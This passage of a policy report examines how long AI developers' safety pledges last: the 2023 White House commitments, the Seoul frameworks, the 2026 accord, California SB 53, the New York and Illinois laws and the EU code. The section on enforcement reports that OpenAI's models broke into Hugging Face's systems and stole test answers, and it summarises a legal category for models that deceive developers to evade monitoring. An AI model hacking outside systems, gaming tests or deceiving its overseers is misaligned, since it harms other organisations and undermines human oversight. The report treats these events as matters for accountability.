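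In practice, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in 2026 without waiting for a rival to do the same. OpenAI held back its training in July and August, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November.

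## Joint pledges to governments, from 2023 to the 2026 White House accord

Leading AI developers have made three sets of joint pledges to governments since 2023. All are less demanding than a joint pause, which no AI company has agreed to. How long such pledges last depends partly on whether the government presses the signatories to keep them or loses interest after announcing the deal.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | White House accord, September 2026 |
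|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 15 companies, plus Apple in 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | 6 companies |
| Main terms | Eight promises on testing, security and openness | A published safety framework, and no models above its risk thresholds | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Deadlines | None | Framework due by February 2025 | None at signing; later set for 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
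| Monitoring | None | The companies' own disclosures | Auditors that the companies hire, and a White House task force |
| Stated duration | Until regulation covers the same issues | None | None |
| Penalties | None | None | None |

### The 2023 commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of pledges to the Biden White House in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to have people attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, to share what they learned about risks, to protect unreleased model weights and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, to publish reports on what their models could do, to study the risks to society, and to apply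 AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July version covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. In September the White House changed the threshold to the signing company's own best model, which extended coverage to companies whose next model might still be weaker than the industry's best.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang and three colleagues, divides the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

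OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent and Google with 77 per cent. The mean was 53 per cent. Apple scored lowest, with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The July signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September signatories 45 per cent. Both groups had had more than 15 months to publish their evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better. The scores also suggest that the type of company matters more than the date it signed. Six of the seven July companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, and those six had the highest scores. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, about the same as the weaker September companies.

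Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. (The study's results section gives 22.9 per cent, but its individual scores add up to 8 of the 48 available points, which is 17 per cent.) Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security and kept the details private, because describing defences can help an attacker. Others largely do not develop models and had few weights to protect. The average for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92 per cent, but half the companies had no models that produced either, and most of those received full marks, which raised the average.

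These scores measure what companies had disclosed by one date, so they cannot show how long a promise lasted. A company with 50 per cent might have been improving steadily, or might have scored 80 a year earlier and stopped publishing. Part of the search covered anything a company had done since the start of 2023, so a practice that began that year and ended the next could still have earned a point. A zero can mean that the company dropped a practice, never started it, or never wrote about it. Measuring how long promises last would require scoring the same indicators every year and recording when a company lost a point.

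### When the sponsoring government changed

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, in January 2025. The company pledges were separate from that order, and Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid them. But the Biden White House had promised to keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities, and there is little sign that the Trump administration did the same.

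In March 2025 the Midas Project, the watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had removed the 2023 commitments from its website. Anthropic replied that it still stood by them and would add a section showing how its work matched them. The episode suggests that a company could stop mentioning the pledges without the government objecting, but that Anthropic did not want to be seen abandoning them.

Some of the substance returned under a new name. In June 2026 Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary system for giving the government access to certain advanced models before release. A legal commentary on Mondaq calls the order a notable departure for an administration that had consistently resisted anything it saw as slowing AI. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, suggests the order can also be seen as continuing the 2023 approach,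 with the focus moved to cybersecurity and national security.

The government and the leading developers met in August to work out a voluntary framework, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the text stayed private. Outsiders cannot count breaches of rules they have not seen, and they may not notice if those rules are weakened.

No one revoked or enforced the 2023 pledges, and the companies kept up some of the practices. If only withdrawal counts as an end, the pledges have lasted more than three years, longer than nearly all the individual company promises whose end dates are known. This is partly because they cost the government nothing and had no programme to close. The EPA's Performance Track needed staff and a budget, which gave a new administrator a reason to close it.

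The pledges' stated end point, regulation of the same issues, is also hard to apply. Some later laws overlap with the pledges, but the pledges range from securing model weights to educating students, and no single law is likely to replace them all at once. Some could therefore become obsolete while others remain in force.

### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, are easier to check because they required a document by a fixed date. The British and South Korean governments hosted the summit, and the signatories included companies from France, China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable. Companies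 also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

Combining the publication dates with METR's December 2025 survey of frameworks gives the following count.

| Outcome | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Framework published by the Paris summit | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | 10 |
| Published by the spring of 2025, exact date uncertain | Nvidia | 1 |
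| Draft by the summit, full version in August 2025 | xAI | 1 |
| Not among the frameworks in METR's survey | IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, 01.AI | 8 |

The deadline seems to have had an effect, since Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published in the first ten days of February 2025. But ten months later, eight of the twenty companies had still produced nothing that met METR's definition. A looser definition that accepted general policies on responsible AI might reduce that number.

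If non-delivery counts as a breach, about two-fifths of the Seoul pledges failed on a single day, less than nine months after the summit. A constant hazard fitted to the whole period would hide this, because no company could fail to deliver before the deadline, and afterwards the companies that had published could fail only by breaking or changing what they had written. The failures were also not random, since the six members of the Frontier Model Forum that led the White House scores all published on time, while Inflection, which had trailed them, did not. Most of the companies that the Seoul pledge added beyond those six were less likely to deliver, even though the wider membership made the pledge look stronger.

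After publishing their frameworks, Google and OpenAI made parts of them depend on what rivals did, and Anthropic removed its pause commitment in February 2026. These changes are hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to hold back a model above the thresholds, because that promise has no exception for careless rivals. A company could answer that it sets its own thresholds and that a risk is tolerable if rivals already pose it. That answer would satisfy the promise's wording but remove much of its protection. None of these companies appears to have formally withdrawn from the Seoul commitments, so a list of signatories would not reflect the changes.

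### Late and missing safety reports

Arguments about compliance have mostly been about reports on individual models. The 2023 commitments required companies to publish a report on each significant new model the commitments covered, and the Seoul commitments required companies to be open about how they were carrying out their promises.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. The company explained that the first release was experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting the commitments and that outside bodies, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had tested the model. Its reply was more about whether it had tested the model than whether it had published the results on time.

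OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying the model did not need one because it was not at the frontier. If "current" in the July 2023 text meant the models available when OpenAI signed, the commitment covered GPT-4.1, which was more capable than GPT-4. If it meant the best models on the day of release, OpenAI was right that the commitment did not require a report.

Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, gave a different defence for the missing Grok 4 model card, saying that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a card only in August 2025, more than a month after the release. It had also missed its own May deadline for finalising its draft framework.

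None of the three companies accepted that it had broken a promise. They relied on terms such as "experimental" and "frontier", which the commitments did not define precisely, or on tests that outsiders could not examine. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had met them, and suggest a public report on each promise six months after signing. Either measure would have made these disputes easier to settle.

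### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The third round came on 29 September 2026, when Trump signed the accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Five of the six companies had made commitments at the Seoul summit, and Nvidia had joined those commitments later. All except xAI had also made the 2023 commitments. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

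*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarises press reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the idea for the accord and circulated a draft. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the other companies agreed to it. Both companies had joined the two earlier rounds of pledges and had above-average compliance records.

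Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the accord calls for:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure it does not break into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and problems get fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
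- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord is more specific than the 2023 commitments about who should check a company's work, but it mostly leaves open what the controls should be. For instance, it does not specify how dangerous a model must be before the company stops training it.

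Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. They also report that the companies were already taking some of the steps, or had promised them before. This makes the accord easier to keep, but it also makes compliance weaker evidence that the companies are willing to take on new burdens.

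Supporters disagree about what should follow. Dario Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord a start, but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as mission accomplished. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law. If those who see it as a start prevail, legislation could end the accord even if no company has broken it. The accord may instead stay in place for years without stronger rules if Sacks's view wins out. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and changes to the competitive race would reduce the risks.

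### Deadlines for the accord

The accord had no timetable when the companies signed it. On 15 October the White House task force on AI, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, adopted its charter. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that this began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to answer questions about how the government should handle AI. The task force also told the laboratories to report incidents and warned that failing to take responsibility would not be tolerated, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

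On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Due date | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
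| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance (an aim only) |

The pledges remain voluntary, and the companies face no penalty for missing a date. They also did not agree on when the auditors must finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and then wait a year for the first audit. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says only that the companies "will aim" to hold the board meeting, so failing to hold it would not strictly break a promise.

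### What would count as early failure

These dates make it possible to choose a rule before the results are known. A reasonable rule would allow 30 days' grace, because a short delay need not mean that a company has given up. (Anthropic once finished a round of tests three days late.) A company's pledge would then have failed early if

- by 30 January 2027 it had not confirmed that it had a safety team, named its auditor and published its roadmap;
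- by 2 March 2027 it had not confirmed that its minimum standards were in place;
- at any time it left the accord or openly refused to carry out one of the four layers.

The rule treats silence as failure. This could be unfair to a company that hired an auditor without announcing it, since only the roadmap has to be public. But in the study of corporate emissions targets, many more companies stopped reporting than openly failed, so giving silent companies the benefit of the doubt would risk missing failures. The White House could resolve most doubtful cases by publishing what each company had done.

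If the task force and the companies agreed to postpone the dates, that would count as a weakening, even though nobody had missed a deadline. So would an agreement that an auditor need not be independent.

One company's lapse should not count as the failure of the whole accord. Six companies with five dated tasks each have 30 deadlines to meet. If each deadline had a 95 per cent chance of being met, independently of the others, the chance of meeting all 30 would be only 21 per cent. It would be more worrying if several companies missed the same task, or if one left the accord, because after one bank left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, others soon followed.

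Full compliance by the end of January would be only modestly encouraging, because forming a team and hiring an auditor cost these companies little, and they can keep improving their models while they do it. A harder test will come when an auditor first finds a serious fault that a company can fix only by delaying a release.

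## Safety commitments written into law

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has a code of practice for companies that offer general-purpose models there. These rules give a company a legal reason to keep its promises, but they do little good if the company can delete a promise whenever it wants. The rules for amending a framework therefore matter as much as the duty to follow it.

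Legislators mostly started from what companies were already doing. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) notes that major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as a best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. New York's legislators copied this finding almost word for word.

### Fixed duties and free content

SB 53 applies in full to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Their frameworks must cover ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. A company must describe how it "approaches" each topic, but the law does not specify which tests to run, how dangerous a model may be, or when to stop. GovAI's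 *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how California is carrying out the law, explains that because companies have much of the expertise, they design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and officials check their claims.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covers the same ten topics. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which gives the state stronger grounds to object to a vague framework. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can also add reporting rules without going back to the legislature.

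Illinois went further with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report any material failure to meet the law's requirements, which include following the developer's own framework. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result.

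The EU's code is a voluntary way to meet binding duties under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Signatories promise that their frameworks will be at least "state-of-the-art", according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They also promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. This is a pause commitment with no exception for when rivals are careless. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it must justify them and include a safety margin. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed the code in 2025, so the promise still applied to Anthropic after it dropped its own pause commitment in February 2026.

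| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Adopt, follow and give to the EU's AI Office |
| Who chooses thresholds and safeguards | The company | The company | The company | The company, but they must be state of the art |
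| Amending the framework | Publish the new text and reasons within 30 days | Same | Same | Log changes and reasons; unredacted copy to the AI Office within five business days |
| Reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No, but outside evaluators get access to models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

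The Illinois penalties come from the General Assembly's engrossed bill, an earlier version of the act. All three states penalize companies that fail to publish a framework or fail to follow their own.

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. SB 53 applies in full to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of that amount. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the same fine is 0.005 per cent of revenue, while the EU could fine it up to $600 million. Fines under the state laws could add up if there were several violations, but it is unclear how a court would count them. If a company promised a test and then released five models without it, a court could find one violation or five.

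### Deleting a safeguard under SB 53

Suppose a company's framework promises that outside experts will test its safeguards against biological weapons before every release. The tests take six weeks, a rival has stopped doing them, and the company wants to remove the promise. Under SB 53, it must

1. keep following the old text until it changes it, or risk a penalty;
2. decide whether the deletion is a "material modification", which the law does not define, as DLA Piper (2025) points out;
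3. if so, publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days;
4. avoid materially false or misleading statements about the risk and how it manages it;
5. summarise in the report on its next frontier model how far outside evaluators were involved.

The company can delete its commitment to outside testing without anyone's permission or a waiting period. The law sets no standard for the justification, so "our competitors do not do this" would probably be enough. The company must still describe its approach to outside testing, one of the ten required topics, but a sentence such as "we use outside testers where we judge it useful" does that. The attorney general could penalise the company for hiding the change or lying about it, but has no clear power to penalise the deletion itself.

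The 30-day deadline for publishing changes also leaves a gap. The company could adopt the new text on 1 March, release an untested model on 2 March, publish the change on 31 March and argue that it had met the deadline. But the law requires it to comply with a framework that it has published, and on 2 March the published framework would still commit it to the tests. A cautious company would publish first, which need not delay the release by more than a day.

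New York and Illinois have the same amendment rule. If a company deleted a promise from its framework, an Illinois auditor would check whether the company had followed the framework and could recommend better ways of ensuring compliance, but could not restore the promise. The EU code is more demanding because the company would have to defend the shorter framework as state of the art to a regulator that had seen the unredacted text. The company must also assess at least once a year whether its framework is adequate and record any failures to follow it, but it does not need the AI Office's approval before making the change.

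SB 53 makes it riskier for the companies it covers to delete safety commitments quietly. When they make a material change, they now have to publish the new text and their reasons, which journalists and rivals can then criticize.

A company can also limit what the law covers by choosing which document to use as its legal framework. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. OpenAI published a separate document for its legal duties in May 2026. The more ambitious promises may therefore fall outside the framework the state can enforce. The ban on misleading statements still offers some protection, because it covers anything a developer says about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or how it manages that risk.

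SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic removed its pause commitment. Anthropic published the new policy with a long explanation, which would have satisfied SB 53's amendment rule even if the policy had been the framework the law requires.

### Which part of a promise the law replaces

When measuring how long safety commitments last, it helps to count a safety framework as two promises. The first is to have a public framework and report on it. SB 53 made this a legal requirement in January 2026 for the companies it covers, so they can no longer abandon it. The second is to apply particular thresholds and safeguards. Companies still set these themselves and can weaken them, although breaking this promise while it stands is now illegal. Counting the whole framework as "replaced by law" would hide any later weakening of the second promise.

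The law penalizes outright breach but leaves promises easy to amend, so some companies may rewrite promises that they would otherwise have broken. Suppose that, before the law, the hazard of breach is 0.1 a year and the hazard of weakening is 0.2. The law cuts the hazard of breach to 0.03, but the hazard of weakening rises to 0.26 as companies amend their frameworks instead of breaching them. More promises then end openly, through amendment, but the total hazard falls only from 0.30 to 0.29, and the half-life rises only from 2.3 to 2.4 years.

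These numbers are invented, and the effect could be larger, because having to justify every material change in public may discourage companies from making some of them. But the legal risk could also give companies a reason to promise less in the first place.

### Disputes and enforcement so far

California does not appear to have penalised anyone under SB 53 by early December 2026. The first prominent allegation came in February, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denied. They disagreed over the wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Under SB 53, a company can break the law by failing to follow its own framework, but only the attorney general can take such a case to court. The law excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework, so a company that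 honestly misread its framework might still be liable. Ambiguous wording might protect the company, because the state would first have to show what it had promised.

Safety laws are also limited by what they cover. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law as a state senator, called this a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

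Much of the problem comes from the definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of its four categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Stealing test answers from another company's servers does not easily fit any of these categories. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their shorter deadlines would not have helped.

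The training threshold could leave out other incidents. If a developer built a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, it would not have to report an incident involving that model, although SB 53 encourages it to. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions. From the same date, state officials must publish yearly summaries of incident reports and whistleblower complaints. The summaries will be anonymous, so they may show how often problems occur but not which company failed to follow its framework.

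The European Commission gained the power in August 2026 to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer of general-purpose models yet.

### How long the rules last

Binding rules can also disappear quickly. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share their safety test results. A president can revoke an executive order alone, and President Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, just under 15 months later. The voluntary pledges of 2023 had less legal force but outlasted it.

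A state law is harder to remove because the legislature must repeal it, a court must strike it down, or Congress must override it. Nyarko found that American treaties outlast executive agreements, which is weak evidence for the same point.

The state laws lost many of their stricter terms before they took effect, so measuring how long their commitments last from that date would leave out these changes. A committee version of SB 53 required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, but the final law does not. The bill's maximum penalty also fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later analysis for the California Legislature. In New York, legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it that December after negotiating amendments,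 which became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text has no such ban. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90 per cent, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Opponents of state regulation have also tried to override it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later, amid a debate over federal preemption (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

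States have continued to legislate. Illinois passed its law in 2026, and *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) presents it as part of a state effort to create a national standard. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) points to growing tension in American AI governance at the end of September, when Newsom was deciding on another set of AI bills. His deadline fell one day after the White House accord. More recently, California's attorney general and a state senator introduced a bill to strengthen the rules and set "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

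Congress could still replace the state rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and Illinois will let companies follow an equivalent federal standard instead of its own law if that standard includes independent audits. But *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that none of the three main federal proposals in early December 2026 would override stronger state laws. None of the three has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, but their other requirements differ.

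- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would give the regulator this power without setting binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

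Under any of these bills, a company could no longer decide alone whether a model was safe enough to release. But the FRONTIER Act would still leave companies to write their own safety standards, much as the state laws do.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have survived pressure for delay. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year postponement, and SecurityWeek reported no sign that the Commission would agree. The rules began to apply the following month, though companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying separate rules for high-risk uses of AI by up to 16 months, but kept August 2026 as the start of enforcement for general-purpose models. Companies can rely on the EU's code of practice to show compliance only until the EU publishes a formal technical standard.

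The record is too short for a useful estimate of how long such laws last. By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for 11 months and the EU duties for 16, with no repeal. If both faced the same constant risk of repeal, those 27 months combined would be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a rate as high as about 1.3 a year for each law, which implies a half-life of only six months. Adding the executive order gives one ending in about 42 months and a half-life of 2.4 years, but this treats the order as if it were a statute, although a new president could cancel it on the first day in office.

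## Which features go with longer survival

Treaties, cartels, programmes, professional norms and company pledges differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot isolate the effect of a single feature. But it can show whether an explanation fits several kinds of promise or only one.

In the table, the cost of leaving means lost profit, benefits or reputation. An outside penalty is one that a court, government or professional body can impose. Most of the ratings are judgements. The lifetimes are only roughly comparable, because some promises are still in force and others ended as planned.

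| Case and lifetime | Who can change or end it alone | Cost of leaving | Visibility of a breach | Outside penalty | Depends on rivals | Cost of keeping it rises with technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 30 years | Either state, by leaving | Low | High | None | Yes | Yes |
| INF Treaty, 31 years | Either state, by leaving | Low | High, lower after 2001 | None | Yes | Slightly |
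| New START, 15 years | Either state, by leaving | Low | High until 2023 | None | Yes | Slightly |
| Military alliances, half-life about 15 years | Either member | Medium | High in wartime | None | Partly | No |
| Nuclear export groups, over 45 years so far | Each government, for its own exports | Low | Low | None | Partly | Slightly |
| International cartels, median 7 years | Any member | High | Medium | For taking part | Yes | No |
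| Performance Track, 9 years | The EPA | Low | Low | Removal | No | No |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance, 4.5 years | Any bank, by leaving | Low | Medium | For taking part | Yes | No |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 7 months | Any laboratory, for itself | Medium | High | None | Yes | Yes |
| 14-day embryo limit, 42 years as a norm | The stem-cell society, or parliaments where it is law | Medium | Medium | Criminal law in some countries | Slightly | Yes, from 2016 |
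| Ban on medical advertising, 135 years | The AMA | High | High | Expulsion; later, legal action against the ban | Yes | No |
| Google's ban on AI for weapons, 80 months | Google | Medium | Medium | None | Partly | Yes |
| Anthropic's pause commitment, 29 months | Anthropic | Medium | Medium | None | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's computing pledge, 10 months | OpenAI | Low | Low | None | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's limits on military use, still in force | Anthropic | Medium | Low | For keeping them | Slightly | Yes |
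| 2023 White House commitments, over 3 years so far | Any company, for itself | Low | Low | None | Partly | Slightly |
| Seoul commitments, 2.5 years so far | Any company, for itself | Low | High for a missing framework, otherwise low | None | Yes | Yes |
| 2026 White House accord, 2 months so far | Any company, for itself | Medium | Medium | None | Yes | Yes |
| Frameworks under SB 53, 11 months so far | The company, within set topics | Companies cannot leave | Medium | Fines | Partly | Yes |

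### Who controls the promise

In most of these cases, each party could end its own part alone, so that cannot explain why some promises outlasted others by decades. In larger samples, Nyarko found that Senate-approved treaties outlast executive agreements. Leeds and Savun found a 55 per cent lower hazard of violation in alliances with democratic members, whose leaders usually face more obstacles to a sudden change of policy. But in Leeds and Savun's data, ratification made no significant difference to violation, and American presidents left the ABM and INF treaties without a vote.

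The evidence from AI companies is anecdotal and mixed. Companies had sole control of the pledges they dropped within 16 months, but Google also had sole control of its weapons ban and kept it for 80 months.

### Costs and penalties

Leeds and Savun provide the best statistical evidence that commitments last longer when members would lose something by leaving. They found that governments were less likely to violate alliances that also covered trade or other subjects, presumably because they could lose those benefits too. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance offers anecdotal support, since leaving became easier once other banks had left. Peacetime military coordination is evidence against the idea, because it is expensive to set up, but alliances that included it were violated more often.

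Levenstein and Suslow found that punishment went with shorter cartel lives. This doesn't show that the threat of punishment is useless, because nearly every cartel relied on it, which left no comparison group without it.

Outsiders can also penalize people for keeping a promise. This happened to cartel members, the doctors' association, the banks and Anthropic, which the government blacklisted for refusing to lift its military limits. Such penalties do not always end the promise. Anthropic has kept its limits, and Levenstein and Suslow found in American data that a stronger amnesty policy for cartel members who confess had no significant effect on break-ups. The evidence that penalties for breaking a promise make it last longer is mostly anecdotal. One example is the century in which medical societies could expel doctors who advertised.

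### Visibility of a breach

The INF Treaty ended despite strong verification. It is not a clean test, because the right to inspect had lapsed 18 years earlier, but it does show how detecting violations can shorten an agreement's life. Once the United States had accused Russia of cheating and failed to change Russia's behaviour, it had a public reason to leave. The nuclear export groups have no inspectors and have lasted longer.

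The statistical results on cartels and environmental programmes are too weak to show whether commitments last longer when violations are easy to detect. Easy detection probably does more to make parties comply than to keep an agreement in force. Biologists kept to a moratorium that they could hardly have broken unnoticed, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention has stayed in force despite suspected secret violations.

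### Rivals and rising costs

Commitments tend to end sooner when they depend on what rivals do, and this finding has the broadest support. In statistical data, alliances were more likely to end early after a shift in either member's power. Outside producers also broke up several cartels, and China's missiles weakened the American case for staying in the INF Treaty. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Three short pauses are evidence against this pattern. Biologists in competing laboratories all observed the DNA moratorium, and OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training in 2026 without waiting for a rival.

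AI Lab Watch, which tracks company commitments, suggests a conditional promise for steps that would be burdensome and ineffective if one company took them alone. The company would commit to act if it were assured that every other leading developer would too, and would explain how it could get that assurance. The company would have no reason to withdraw such a promise because its rivals were careless, but the promise would have no effect until those rivals agreed to act too.

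None of the statistical studies measures whether a promise becomes harder to keep as technology advances, although this may matter more for AI than any other feature. Anecdotes suggest that it matters. Scientists reconsidered the embryo limit in the month they first came close to it, and Anthropic dropped its pause commitment as its models approached a threshold. Promises can also become easier to keep. Plants in the 33/50 programme went on recycling waste long after it ended, probably because they had already bought the equipment.

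### Durable forms for easy promises

A feature can predict survival without causing it if people choose that feature for promises they expect to keep. Suppose half of all promises are easy to keep, with a hazard of 0.05 a year, and half are hard to keep, with a hazard of 0.4. Companies put 80 per cent of the easy promises and 20 per cent of the hard ones into a formal contract, and the contract has no effect on survival. After three years, 75 per cent of the contracts are still in force, compared with 41 per cent of the other promises. An observer who could not tell easy promises from hard ones would wrongly conclude that contracts make promises last longer.

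In *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, Swaine suspects something similar in Nyarko's results. Presidents and senators may insist on a treaty when they expect an agreement to bring large benefits or costs, and such agreements may last longer whether or not they are treaties. Some agreements, which Swaine calls "zombie pacts", also stay on the official list long after they have become irrelevant.

Koremenos (2019) argues in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that planned end dates could explain the gap. In a sample of 76 agreements involving the United States, executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to deal with unpredictable conditions and to have a planned end date. Leeds and Savun acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of an alliance's design from the circumstances that led governments to choose it, and no regression can control for what the signatories privately expected.

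### Depth against duration

A promise may also last because it requires very little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They were answering scholars who concluded that enforcement hardly matters because states mostly comply with treaties even when enforcement is weak. They compare this reasoning to judging school orchestras by their mistakes, when an orchestra that rehearses less can avoid mistakes by choosing easier music.

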